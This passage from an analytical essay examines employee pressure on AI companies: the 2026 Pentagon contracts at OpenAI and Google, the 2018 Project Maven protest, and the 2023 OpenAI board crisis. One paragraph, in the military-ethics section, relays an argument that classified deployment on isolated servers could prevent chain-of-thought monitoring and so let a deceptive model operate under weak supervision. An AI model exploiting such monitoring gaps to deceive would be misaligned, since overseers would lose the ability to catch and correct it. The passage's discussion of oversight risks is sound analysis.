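More than 100 of Google's AI staff also took a more private route, writing to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same two limits on its Gemini models, The Decoder reported. Dean had already spoken up for Anthropic's position, so he was likely to agree with them.

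### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement on 27 February, about a day after the press first reported a count of signatures. Sam Altman had told employees that the government was willing to include the company's "red lines" in the contract, according to Fortune (2026). Gizmodo reports that 96 OpenAI employees had signed the letter before the announcement.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the term Anthropic had refused. The limits that follow rely heavily on existing rules. For example, one clause bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own, but only where a law, a regulation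 or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control.

OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws or policies later. It also relies on practical safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved.

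Outsiders were sceptical. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof. The first version of the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention data bought from commercial brokers, the loophole Amodei had described two days earlier.

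On 2 March OpenAI published additional terms that bar the Pentagon from intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data about them. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The added terms did not mention autonomous weapons, the letter's other concern.

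### Did staff cause the change?

Several OpenAI employees had criticised the deal under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". Leo Gao, who works on keeping powerful models under control, questioned whether the deal's safeguards were strong enough. KVIA reported that after the revision, Jasmine Wang, who works on safety, asked for "independent legal counsel" to examine the new wording.

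Managers took this seriously. Altman announced the new terms in a message he had written for staff and conceded that the company "shouldn't have rushed". The Information reported that he and two colleagues, Katrina Mulligan and Boaz Barak, explained the contract to employees in more detail to calm their concerns. KQ2 quotes a current employee who said many colleagues accepted the need to support the government but felt that OpenAI had rushed a very important contract.

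Customers were angry too, and some cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. The Decoder credits both groups with getting OpenAI's attention. OpenAI says it added the new wording to make its principles as clear as possible. The Pentagon also had to agree to the wording, and one of its officials told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon had no plans for such surveillance, it gave up little by agreeing.

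Staff pressure probably helped bring about the revision, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI would have left the contract alone if only its customers had complained. The letter's signers also didn't get their main request, which was for OpenAI to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. The company agreed to a contract that permits all lawful uses, with limits whose strength outsiders can't fully check.

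### Support for Anthropic in court

Many OpenAI employees, including vice-presidents and department heads, signed another open letter, which asked the Pentagon to withdraw Anthropic's supply-chain label. This letter was much safer for senior staff to sign because OpenAI had itself told the government that it opposed the label.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, Google and OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to a case. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports 37 signatories, including Dean. They signed in a personal capacity. Zeff's *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their warning that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness.

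Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California struck down a designation the Pentagon had made under one procurement law, and found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. That ruling depended largely on the government's motives. Staff at Google and OpenAI had no special knowledge of those motives, so their brief probably had little effect on the outcome.

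Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 in September to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under a different law, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would fail to do something the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but they held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s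 Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant one.

### What common knowledge could not do

On the evening of 26 February, an OpenAI researcher who opposed the Pentagon's terms could see that at least 40 colleagues and 160 people at Google agreed with her, and that they could all see the same page. If her manager said that Google would take the contract anyway, she could point out that many of Google's staff objected. Knowing this may have made it easier for people to criticise the deal by name the following week, or to sign the court brief, though some of them would surely have spoken up anyway.

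The Pentagon was negotiating with executives, and Google's leaders could not reliably predict from the letter what OpenAI's leaders would do. Altman reached his agreement within about a day. Google, where most of the signers worked, made its own classified agreement in April.

The signers wrote that they hoped their leaders would refuse, but didn't say what they would do if their leaders didn't. In terms of the bargaining model, their employers had little reason to think that q, the chance of staff leaving, was high. Meanwhile the government was using Anthropic to show how much a company could lose by refusing, which raised C, the employer's loss from giving staff what they wanted.

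A smaller group might have had more leverage. OpenAI's agreement depends on security-cleared engineers to help the government use the models, and on cleared safety researchers to stay involved. Few people can do that work at short notice. If most of them had promised to refuse it under certain conditions, that would have been harder for Altman to ignore than another few hundred signatures.

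## Opposing a contract from inside Google, from Project Maven to 2026

With its classified agreement of April 2026, Google finished abandoning a policy that its staff had won eight years earlier. The policy came out of a dispute over Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 to help analysts review its drone video. Google supplied AI for the project. Kate Conger, who covered the story for Gizmodo, told WNYC Studios that the software classifies what it finds in the footage, such as a house or a car. Google said that the software flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive uses only", Global News reported. This did not reassure many employees, since the reviewer might be looking for a target.

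### The protest of 2018

Many employees first heard of the contract in late February 2018, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). The public learned of it in March. Managers said they were drafting a policy on uses of machine learning and promised staff an update within a few weeks, but by mid-May no policy had appeared. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a staff meeting and later helped host several debates about it between supporters and opponents. Staff also posted heavily on message boards and made anti-Maven stickers, Business Insider reported.

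Opponents wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By 4 April, more than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). By mid-May, nearly 4,000 had signed, or about 5% of Alphabet's roughly 80,000 employees at the time. About a dozen employees had resigned by then.

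Some engineers also withheld their work. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", which isolates a customer's computers from outside networks. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts, but managers postponed it.

Opposition also came from outside Google. More than 90 academics called on the company to leave Maven and support a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. The Tech Workers Coalition, a group of industry employees and activists, started a petition that also urged Amazon and IBM to refuse military work.

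On 31 May The Intercept published leaked emails in which Google executives discussed how much more military business Maven might bring. The next day Google told staff it would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in 2019. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* attributes the decision to the backlash.

A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But Google worked on Maven until the contract ran out, and it said it would continue other work with the military. The new rules might not have excluded Maven anyway, because Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to label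 images.

### Why Google gave way

The Intercept (2019) reported that Google had told employees Maven was "only" a $9 million project. The leaked emails projected $15 million over 18 months and as much as $250 million in the coming years, according to VentureBeat (2018). Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018) gives the $250 million as an annual figure. Even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue of $111 billion.

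Google had more to gain from JEDI, a general cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years, than from Maven. In an email quoted by The Intercept (2018), one executive wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, and called this "priceless". If Google thought it had a 20% chance of winning JEDI and that leaving Maven would halve that chance, leaving would cost it $1 billion in expected revenue, or $100 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue, so the cost of conceding (C in the bargaining model) was low.

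Nobody has published an estimate of how much the dispute hurt Google's recruiting. A dozen resignations hardly matter to a company of 80,000, but one departing employee told Gizmodo they could no longer "in good faith recommend anyone join Google". If even a fraction of the 4,000 signers said the same to friends, Google would have had trouble hiring the AI researchers it was competing for. Some academics who had signed the outside letter were teaching those researchers.

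Google executives were worried about press coverage of Maven before the staff knew the project existed. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, warned colleagues by email that the media might pick up a theme of Google "secretly building AI weapons", and advised them to protect the company's image. The emails also described the subject as "red meat to the media". This concern about publicity is not evidence that the executives would have left Maven without a protest.

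Press coverage is a stronger rival explanation. Google held out against the petition for about two months and conceded one day after the leaked emails appeared. It may have decided earlier, but the timing suggests that exposure mattered. The coverage also depended on employees, though. Reporters got much of their information from them, and had a story largely because thousands of them objected. Staff pressure was probably necessary, and it succeeded partly because Google could satisfy most of the demand by letting a small contract lapse.

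### How the policy wore away

Palantir, a defence software company, took over the Maven contract from Google, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System now helps military staff identify potential targets. The Pentagon has also used the system to run Anthropic's models on classified networks.

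The AI Principles restrained Google for a while. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles and lacked some of the required certifications. But Creative Collaboration's *580+ Google employees including DeepMind researchers urge Pichai* (2026) notes that Google later won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. By May 2025 Google had permission to run an air-gapped system for classified military work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The nine engineers had refused to build that kind of product.

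On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The revised principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law, but they no longer name uses that Google will refuse. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a co-author of the announcement, told *Time* that the change was not a compromise made to keep pursuing advanced AI. He pointed to geopolitical uncertainty and said Google needed to work with governments because "we can't take for granted anymore" that democratic values would win.

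Five months later, Google was one of four AI companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers in which the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

### The campaign against the 2026 agreement

In early 2026 Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to stop Google from accepting the "any lawful use" language that Anthropic had refused. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the attempt in detail, but it is one participant's account, and Turner is openly angry with several of the people in it.

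Turner thought that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He looked for a few people who would be hard for Google to replace and settled on one, chief scientist Jeff Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Google could break up a larger group by offering its members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million.

About 250 colleagues signed the private letter asking Dean to oppose a deal. Turner found some of them by noting who had hearted his messages in an internal discussion channel, because he understood that Google frowned on open organising there. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body to advise on contracts. The body would have seven seats, two of them held by Google's cloud business, and could delay a deal by at most ten days. Managers could overrule it but would have to disclose this to AI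 staff in a yearly report.

When Dean and Turner had lunch in March, Dean did not take up the idea of leading such a body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received their assessment. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign. Dean had publicly backed Anthropic, but Turner doubts he ever threatened to resign over Google's own deal. Dean left the company that summer, and no public information links his departure to the Pentagon.

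On 27 April more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could not know how the Pentagon used its models on a classified network, and so could not promise to prevent harm. Turner signed although he thought a complete ban was the wrong place to draw the line.

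The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google signed the agreement the same day. The company made no internal announcement, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat.

### What Google agreed to

The contract itself is not public. The known terms come mostly from The Information, which cited a person familiar with the deal:

- The Pentagon may use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".
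- The models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the US, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight".
- Google gets no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said the second term has no legal force because "should not" expresses a wish, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each strike. OpenAI had kept control of its own safety software in its February agreement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Beatrice Nolan that Google's terms were "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence (*Employee revolt once forced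 Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

Google defended the agreement as a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that the company was providing access to commercial models on standard industry terms and still believed AI should not be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

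The letter gathered about 1,000 signatures by early May, but Google kept the contract. Turner left in June, as did René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, although he had a notice period to serve. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) takes its headline from his explanation for leaving. According to EconoTimes, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October over its military work, and the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. Neither the letter nor the resignations are known to have changed the contract's terms.

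### What had changed since 2018

Google gave way in 2018 but held firm in 2026, when it had much more government business to protect, including its share of the $9 billion cloud contract. The direct value of the disputed contracts doesn't explain the change, since Maven might have grown to $250 million and the 2025 prototype contract was worth at most $200 million.

The political risk had grown even more. When Google left Maven, it gave up one line of work. In 2026, the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing the same terms, and Pete Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors would have to stop using Claude altogether. A similar order against Google would have threatened its sales to every company that supplies the armed forces. Google was also fighting the federal government in competition cases. According to Turner, a Pentagon memo gave contractors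 until early July to accept the "any lawful use" language, so Google could not expect to delay the decision for long.

Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers and made it harder for them to organise. That is probably true of most Google engineers, but less true of DeepMind's best researchers, who could command larger offers than ever. Those researchers could have made a serious threat, but the letter's signers did not make one. Alphabet had also grown to nearly 200,000 employees, so even 1,000 signatures came to about 0.5% of the workforce, a tenth of the share who signed in 2018.

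Management had learned from Maven. Laura Nolan said Google had shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which staff had used to organise. Executives debated the Maven contract with its critics in 2018, but many employees in 2026 did not know about the Pentagon contract, according to a DeepMind researcher whom Beatrice Nolan interviewed. Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. After signing the Pentagon contract, Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

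By 2026, rivals were also more willing to take the work. Google was never the only possible supplier, since Amazon had competed for Maven, but on 1 May that year the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing". A buyer that spreads its work across several suppliers loses less when one of them refuses.

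The political threat was probably the biggest of these changes, because it meant that refusing would hurt Google far more, whatever its staff did. Google could still refuse in smaller ways. Turner reports that it stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review. Managers could drop that bid without challenging the Pentagon's policy for the whole industry.

### Whether another supplier will do the work

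Executives often tell staff who object to a contract that if their company turns it down, a less careful company will take it. Maven supports the prediction that another company will take the contract, since Palantir took over and the Pentagon got its software. Google also claimed in 2018 that it was only providing open-source software, which the military could have used without Google's help.

The second half is harder to judge because nobody can compare Palantir's Maven with the version Google would have built. In 2026, Google was arguably the less careful supplier, since it accepted weaker terms than those OpenAI had published.

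One reply is that refusal delays the work. Suppose Google's version of a targeting tool would contribute to 10 wrongful strikes a year, a less careful supplier's version would contribute to 12, and changing suppliers would delay the tool by a year. Over five years, Google's tool would contribute to 50 wrongful strikes and the other supplier's to 48. Over ten years, the totals would be 100 and 108. Because a worse supplier adds harm every year after a one-time delay, this reply is strongest when people can use the delay to pass a law or improve the technology. It fails if the tool prevents more mistakes than it causes, as Google believed Maven would. There is no good public estimate of how long, if at all, Google's departure delayed Maven.

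Other supporters of refusal care more about the precedent it sets. Lovely argues that staff at rival companies also have leverage and may follow an example. There is some evidence that the 2018 protest had a lasting effect on Google's reputation as a military supplier. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that its employees' support for Anthropic in court had added to their concerns.

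That reputation did not stop the agreement, and it may have hurt the protesters' cause, because a customer that expects its supplier to back out has good reason to insist on terms that deny the supplier a veto. The policy didn't spread through the industry either. By May 2026, most leading American AI companies had accepted "any lawful use" terms, and only Anthropic had publicly refused.

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks Google could have walked away and, if it had shown independence earlier, might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. A refusal by Google alone would mostly have sent the contract to another developer, but a joint refusal by three of the best developers would have left the Pentagon with weaker models.

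### Military ethics and catastrophic risk

People who oppose a military contract usually fear how the customer will use AI, such as to kill or watch people, while people who worry about catastrophic risk often fear that the AI will do something nobody asked for. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts Liguori, who left over Google's existing work for the American and Israeli militaries, with researchers who quit because AI might one day turn against humanity. An employee can hold either view without the other; for example, someone who trusts the Pentagon may still think that nobody should train a more powerful model yet.

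Turner argues that classified work combines the two concerns. Google's safety plans discuss monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. That text might reveal that a model is deceiving its users. Turner expects the Pentagon to run Google's models on isolated servers, where Google could not do this monitoring and the military might not have people trained to do it. A deceptive model would then have weak supervision and access to powerful decision-makers. His description of the servers is partly a guess, but it fits the rules for classified networks. The Pentagon could reduce the danger by training its own staff to do the monitoring.

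Google's staff won a written policy in 2018, but management could rewrite it without their consent and did so in 2025. A promise to test models thoroughly or to delay a dangerous release would be just as easy to withdraw unless a contract, a regulator or an outside body protected it.

The success over Maven is harder to repeat when employees want a company to pause training. Journalists and the public could easily understand a drone contract, and it had a price, an expiry date and a single customer, so Google could drop it and keep selling everything else. A company that pauses training puts its whole business at risk if competitors continue. But executives may fear an uncontrollable model themselves, and would then need less persuading than Google's executives, who wanted to keep their customer.

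## Threatening to leave together at OpenAI in November 2023

Google employees who opposed military work mostly signed letters, and a few resigned. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave for another employer. Less than two days after the threat, the board agreed to take him back.

### A board with no duty to investors

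OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit business. Employees and investors could own part of the business, with a cap on their returns, but the charity controlled the company that managed it (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*). The charity's directors therefore had the final say over everything OpenAI did, including who ran it.

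These directors had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Employees and investors had to sign agreements that put the mission ahead of profit, and one advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out that even Microsoft, which invested about $13 billion over several years, had no seat on the board.

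OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who held no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his sworn explanation for waiting, given in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Removal did not seem feasible to him until several directors had left and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly with Sam". The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo in a self-deleting email,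 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, the four other directors removed Altman and took the chairmanship from Brockman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board had expected Brockman to stay as president, but he quit that evening. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

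Over the weekend, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled the others being much more supportive. He said Anthropic's leaders were also excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

Altman came to the office on Sunday 19 November to discuss returning, while investors pressed the board to agree. That night the directors told staff he would not return, OODAloop reported. They replaced Murati, who had been trying to rehire him, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team.

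The staff letter appeared on Monday morning. It accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission and lacking the competence to oversee the company. The signers wanted the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and then all resign, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Otherwise they might join Altman at Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone.

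About 500 people had signed at first. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that the number passed 700 that afternoon, out of about 770 employees. Other outlets published totals of 725 and 730, presumably because they counted at different times. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports the highest figure, 747 out of 770 by the end of the day, or 97% of the staff. Sutskever also signed. He had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now wrote that he deeply regretted it.

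The board held out for another day. Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new board whose other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

### Why the threat was believable

In the bargaining model, the strength of a threat to quit depends on how many people might leave (k), how likely they are to do it (q) and what the employer would lose (D). At OpenAI, k was almost the entire staff, and the directors had good reason to think q was high. Brockman and three senior colleagues had already quit without waiting to see who would join them, and everyone else could follow without a gap in pay if Microsoft kept its promise to hire them.

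Microsoft was evidently serious. According to The American Bazaar, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Musk's case that Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal and had estimated that taking on Altman and his team could cost nearly $25 billion. If that estimate covered all 770 employees, it came to about $32 million each. Nadella was also protecting Microsoft's investment. He said he feared a mass departure and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

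D is less obvious, because the directors were supposed to care about OpenAI's mission, and the share price mattered only if it served the mission. In an invented example, they score each outcome by how well it serves the mission. OpenAI scores 100 under a new chief executive and 60 under Altman, so giving in loses 40 points. If the staff quit and scattered to different employers, the outcome scores 50, because the charity would lose its researchers but no rival would gain the whole team. That makes D 50. If the directors see a 30% chance of a mass departure, refusing has an expected loss of 15 points, which is less than the 40 lost by giving in, so they should refuse.

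Microsoft's offer changes two of these numbers. It raises the probability of a mass departure to, say, 80%. It also makes a departure worse, since the same people would build much the same models at a company that no charity controls. If that outcome scores 20, D rises to 80 and the expected loss from refusing is 64 points, so the directors should give in.

Toner described both effects at the trial in May 2026. According to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, she said the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission.

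The example also helps explain the remark by Toner that angered staff most. Executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. A director who scored a scattered OpenAI at 70 would lose only 30 points if everyone quit, and would refuse to give in even if she were certain everyone would quit. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that his answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no.

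Toner's position was arguably faithful to the agreements employees had signed, but it was a terrible way to persuade them to stay. Those who threatened to leave quoted it in their letter.

The directors had little else to offer. They could not easily pay key people to stay, because they needed willing managers to make the offers, and Murati and several other executives had signed the letter. They also could not credibly promise that the staff's shares would keep their value. A merger with Anthropic might have supplied new leaders and researchers, which would have lowered D, but it fell through before the letter appeared.

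The support of executives also made signing unusually safe, because OpenAI's signers were agreeing with their managers, while Google's protesters had to worry about how theirs would react. The 23 people who had not signed by Monday night probably had more to fear, because they could end up either at a company almost everyone else had left or working for a reinstated Altman.

### What the legal power was worth

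After the crisis, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their "broad discretion" when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct had not required it.

The directors could choose the chief executive but could not make employees work for that person. They also could not easily have stopped the work by letting OpenAI collapse. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft would have kept its stake in the technology whatever happened to OpenAI.

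The directors' legal power gave them something to bargain with, since only they could appoint new directors. The signers had demanded that the whole board resign, but D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman, kept his seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman rejoined the board only after the review ended in March 2024. The letter had suggested Taylor and Hurd, a former congressman, as directors, but only Taylor joined.

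Microsoft also had influence over the new board. Nadella acknowledged in court that, in internal messages, he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, although Microsoft had no formal right to choose any. That makes it hard to say how much of the outcome the staff achieved alone. Investors had been pressing for Altman's return since the day after his dismissal, and the board had refused them on Sunday, before the letter appeared. By signing the letter, almost all the staff then showed that they were prepared to accept Microsoft's offer. Their threat would have been weaker without a place to go, and Microsoft would have gained much less from its offer if they had wanted to stay.

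### Why 747 people signed

Nobody has published a survey of the signers, so their reasons have to be inferred from the letter, later testimony and what they stood to gain.

Many employees were loyal to Altman or to each other. On Monday morning, Murati and others posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Altman and Brockman may have encouraged this loyalty. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports that the two men were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Her evidence is second-hand, and even if the calls took place, nobody knows how many people signed because of them.

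Staff were also angry that the board would not explain itself. They complained in the letter that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations, despite many requests. The directors had Sutskever's memo, but most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, so publishing it would have exposed their interim chief executive as its main source. The memo might not have convinced many people anyway, because Sutskever had not checked Murati's claims with several of the colleagues they concerned, as he admitted in his deposition.

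Sutskever misjudged how employees would react to the dismissal, testifying that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that the board had thought the dismissal would ease the company's internal problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, in which staff could sell some of their shares to investors. Fortune (2023) had reported in October that the price under discussion valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor's *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that the sale was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or thought the price would be lower. Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue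 After Altman Returns* reported that the sale resumed as soon as Altman returned, and that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) confirms that the sale closed by mid-February.

If current employees had sold the full $1 billion in shares, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower, since former employees and other shareholders could sell too. Early employees would also have received far more than recent ones. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the letter "may have meant more" if its signers had not stood to gain from selling their shares.

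The share sale can't explain everything, though their doubt is reasonable. Recent hires probably had few shares to sell, yet 97% of the staff signed. Sutskever, one of the largest individual shareholders, testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, but he had good reason to say so under oath, whatever he felt at the time. His stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

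Other signers wanted to prevent something worse. According to Observer, Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed, and called his reversal a "Hail Mary". Although the letter threatened a move to Microsoft, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed it because she feared that she and her colleagues would otherwise end up there, and she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety.

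Some people probably signed because their colleagues had. By Monday afternoon, more than 700 names were on the letter, and a missing name was more conspicuous than a signature. The last hundred signatures are therefore weak evidence of what those people believed or whether they would have left. The first 500 were stronger evidence for the board, because those people signed before it was clear that nearly everyone would.

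OpenAI never found out how many employees would have left. The signers wrote in one sentence that they "may choose to resign" and in another that they would do so "imminently", which left them some room to change their minds. When Altman formally resumed his job on 29 November, he told the staff that "we didn't lose a single employee". Three researchers who had quit, including Pachocki, came back.

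### Whether the staff defeated safety

A common reading is that OpenAI's employees, with millions of dollars at stake, defeated a board that was trying to keep AI safe. The directors' job was to put the mission ahead of commercial success, and the staff forced most of them out within days after they used their strongest power, which was to fire the CEO. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wrote to California's attorney general about OpenAI, argued that the episode showed the non-profit was subordinate to the business it was supposed to control.

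Some directors did worry about safety. Aprill and colleagues cite a New York Times report that some thought Altman was too focused on expansion. A month before his dismissal, Toner had co-written a paper arguing that the release of ChatGPT had made OpenAI's competitors feel they had to hurry, sometimes at the expense of their own safety reviews. Sutskever thought it almost "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish this, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

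The directors had also struggled to learn what OpenAI was doing. Toner testified at the trial that she had discovered ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. McCauley said that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she expected the stakes to become much higher.

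Other evidence suggests that the dispute was not about safety. The board's announcement did not mention safety. Toner wrote on 29 November 2023 that the directors had not acted out of a desire to slow OpenAI's work. WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development, and attributed it to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman.

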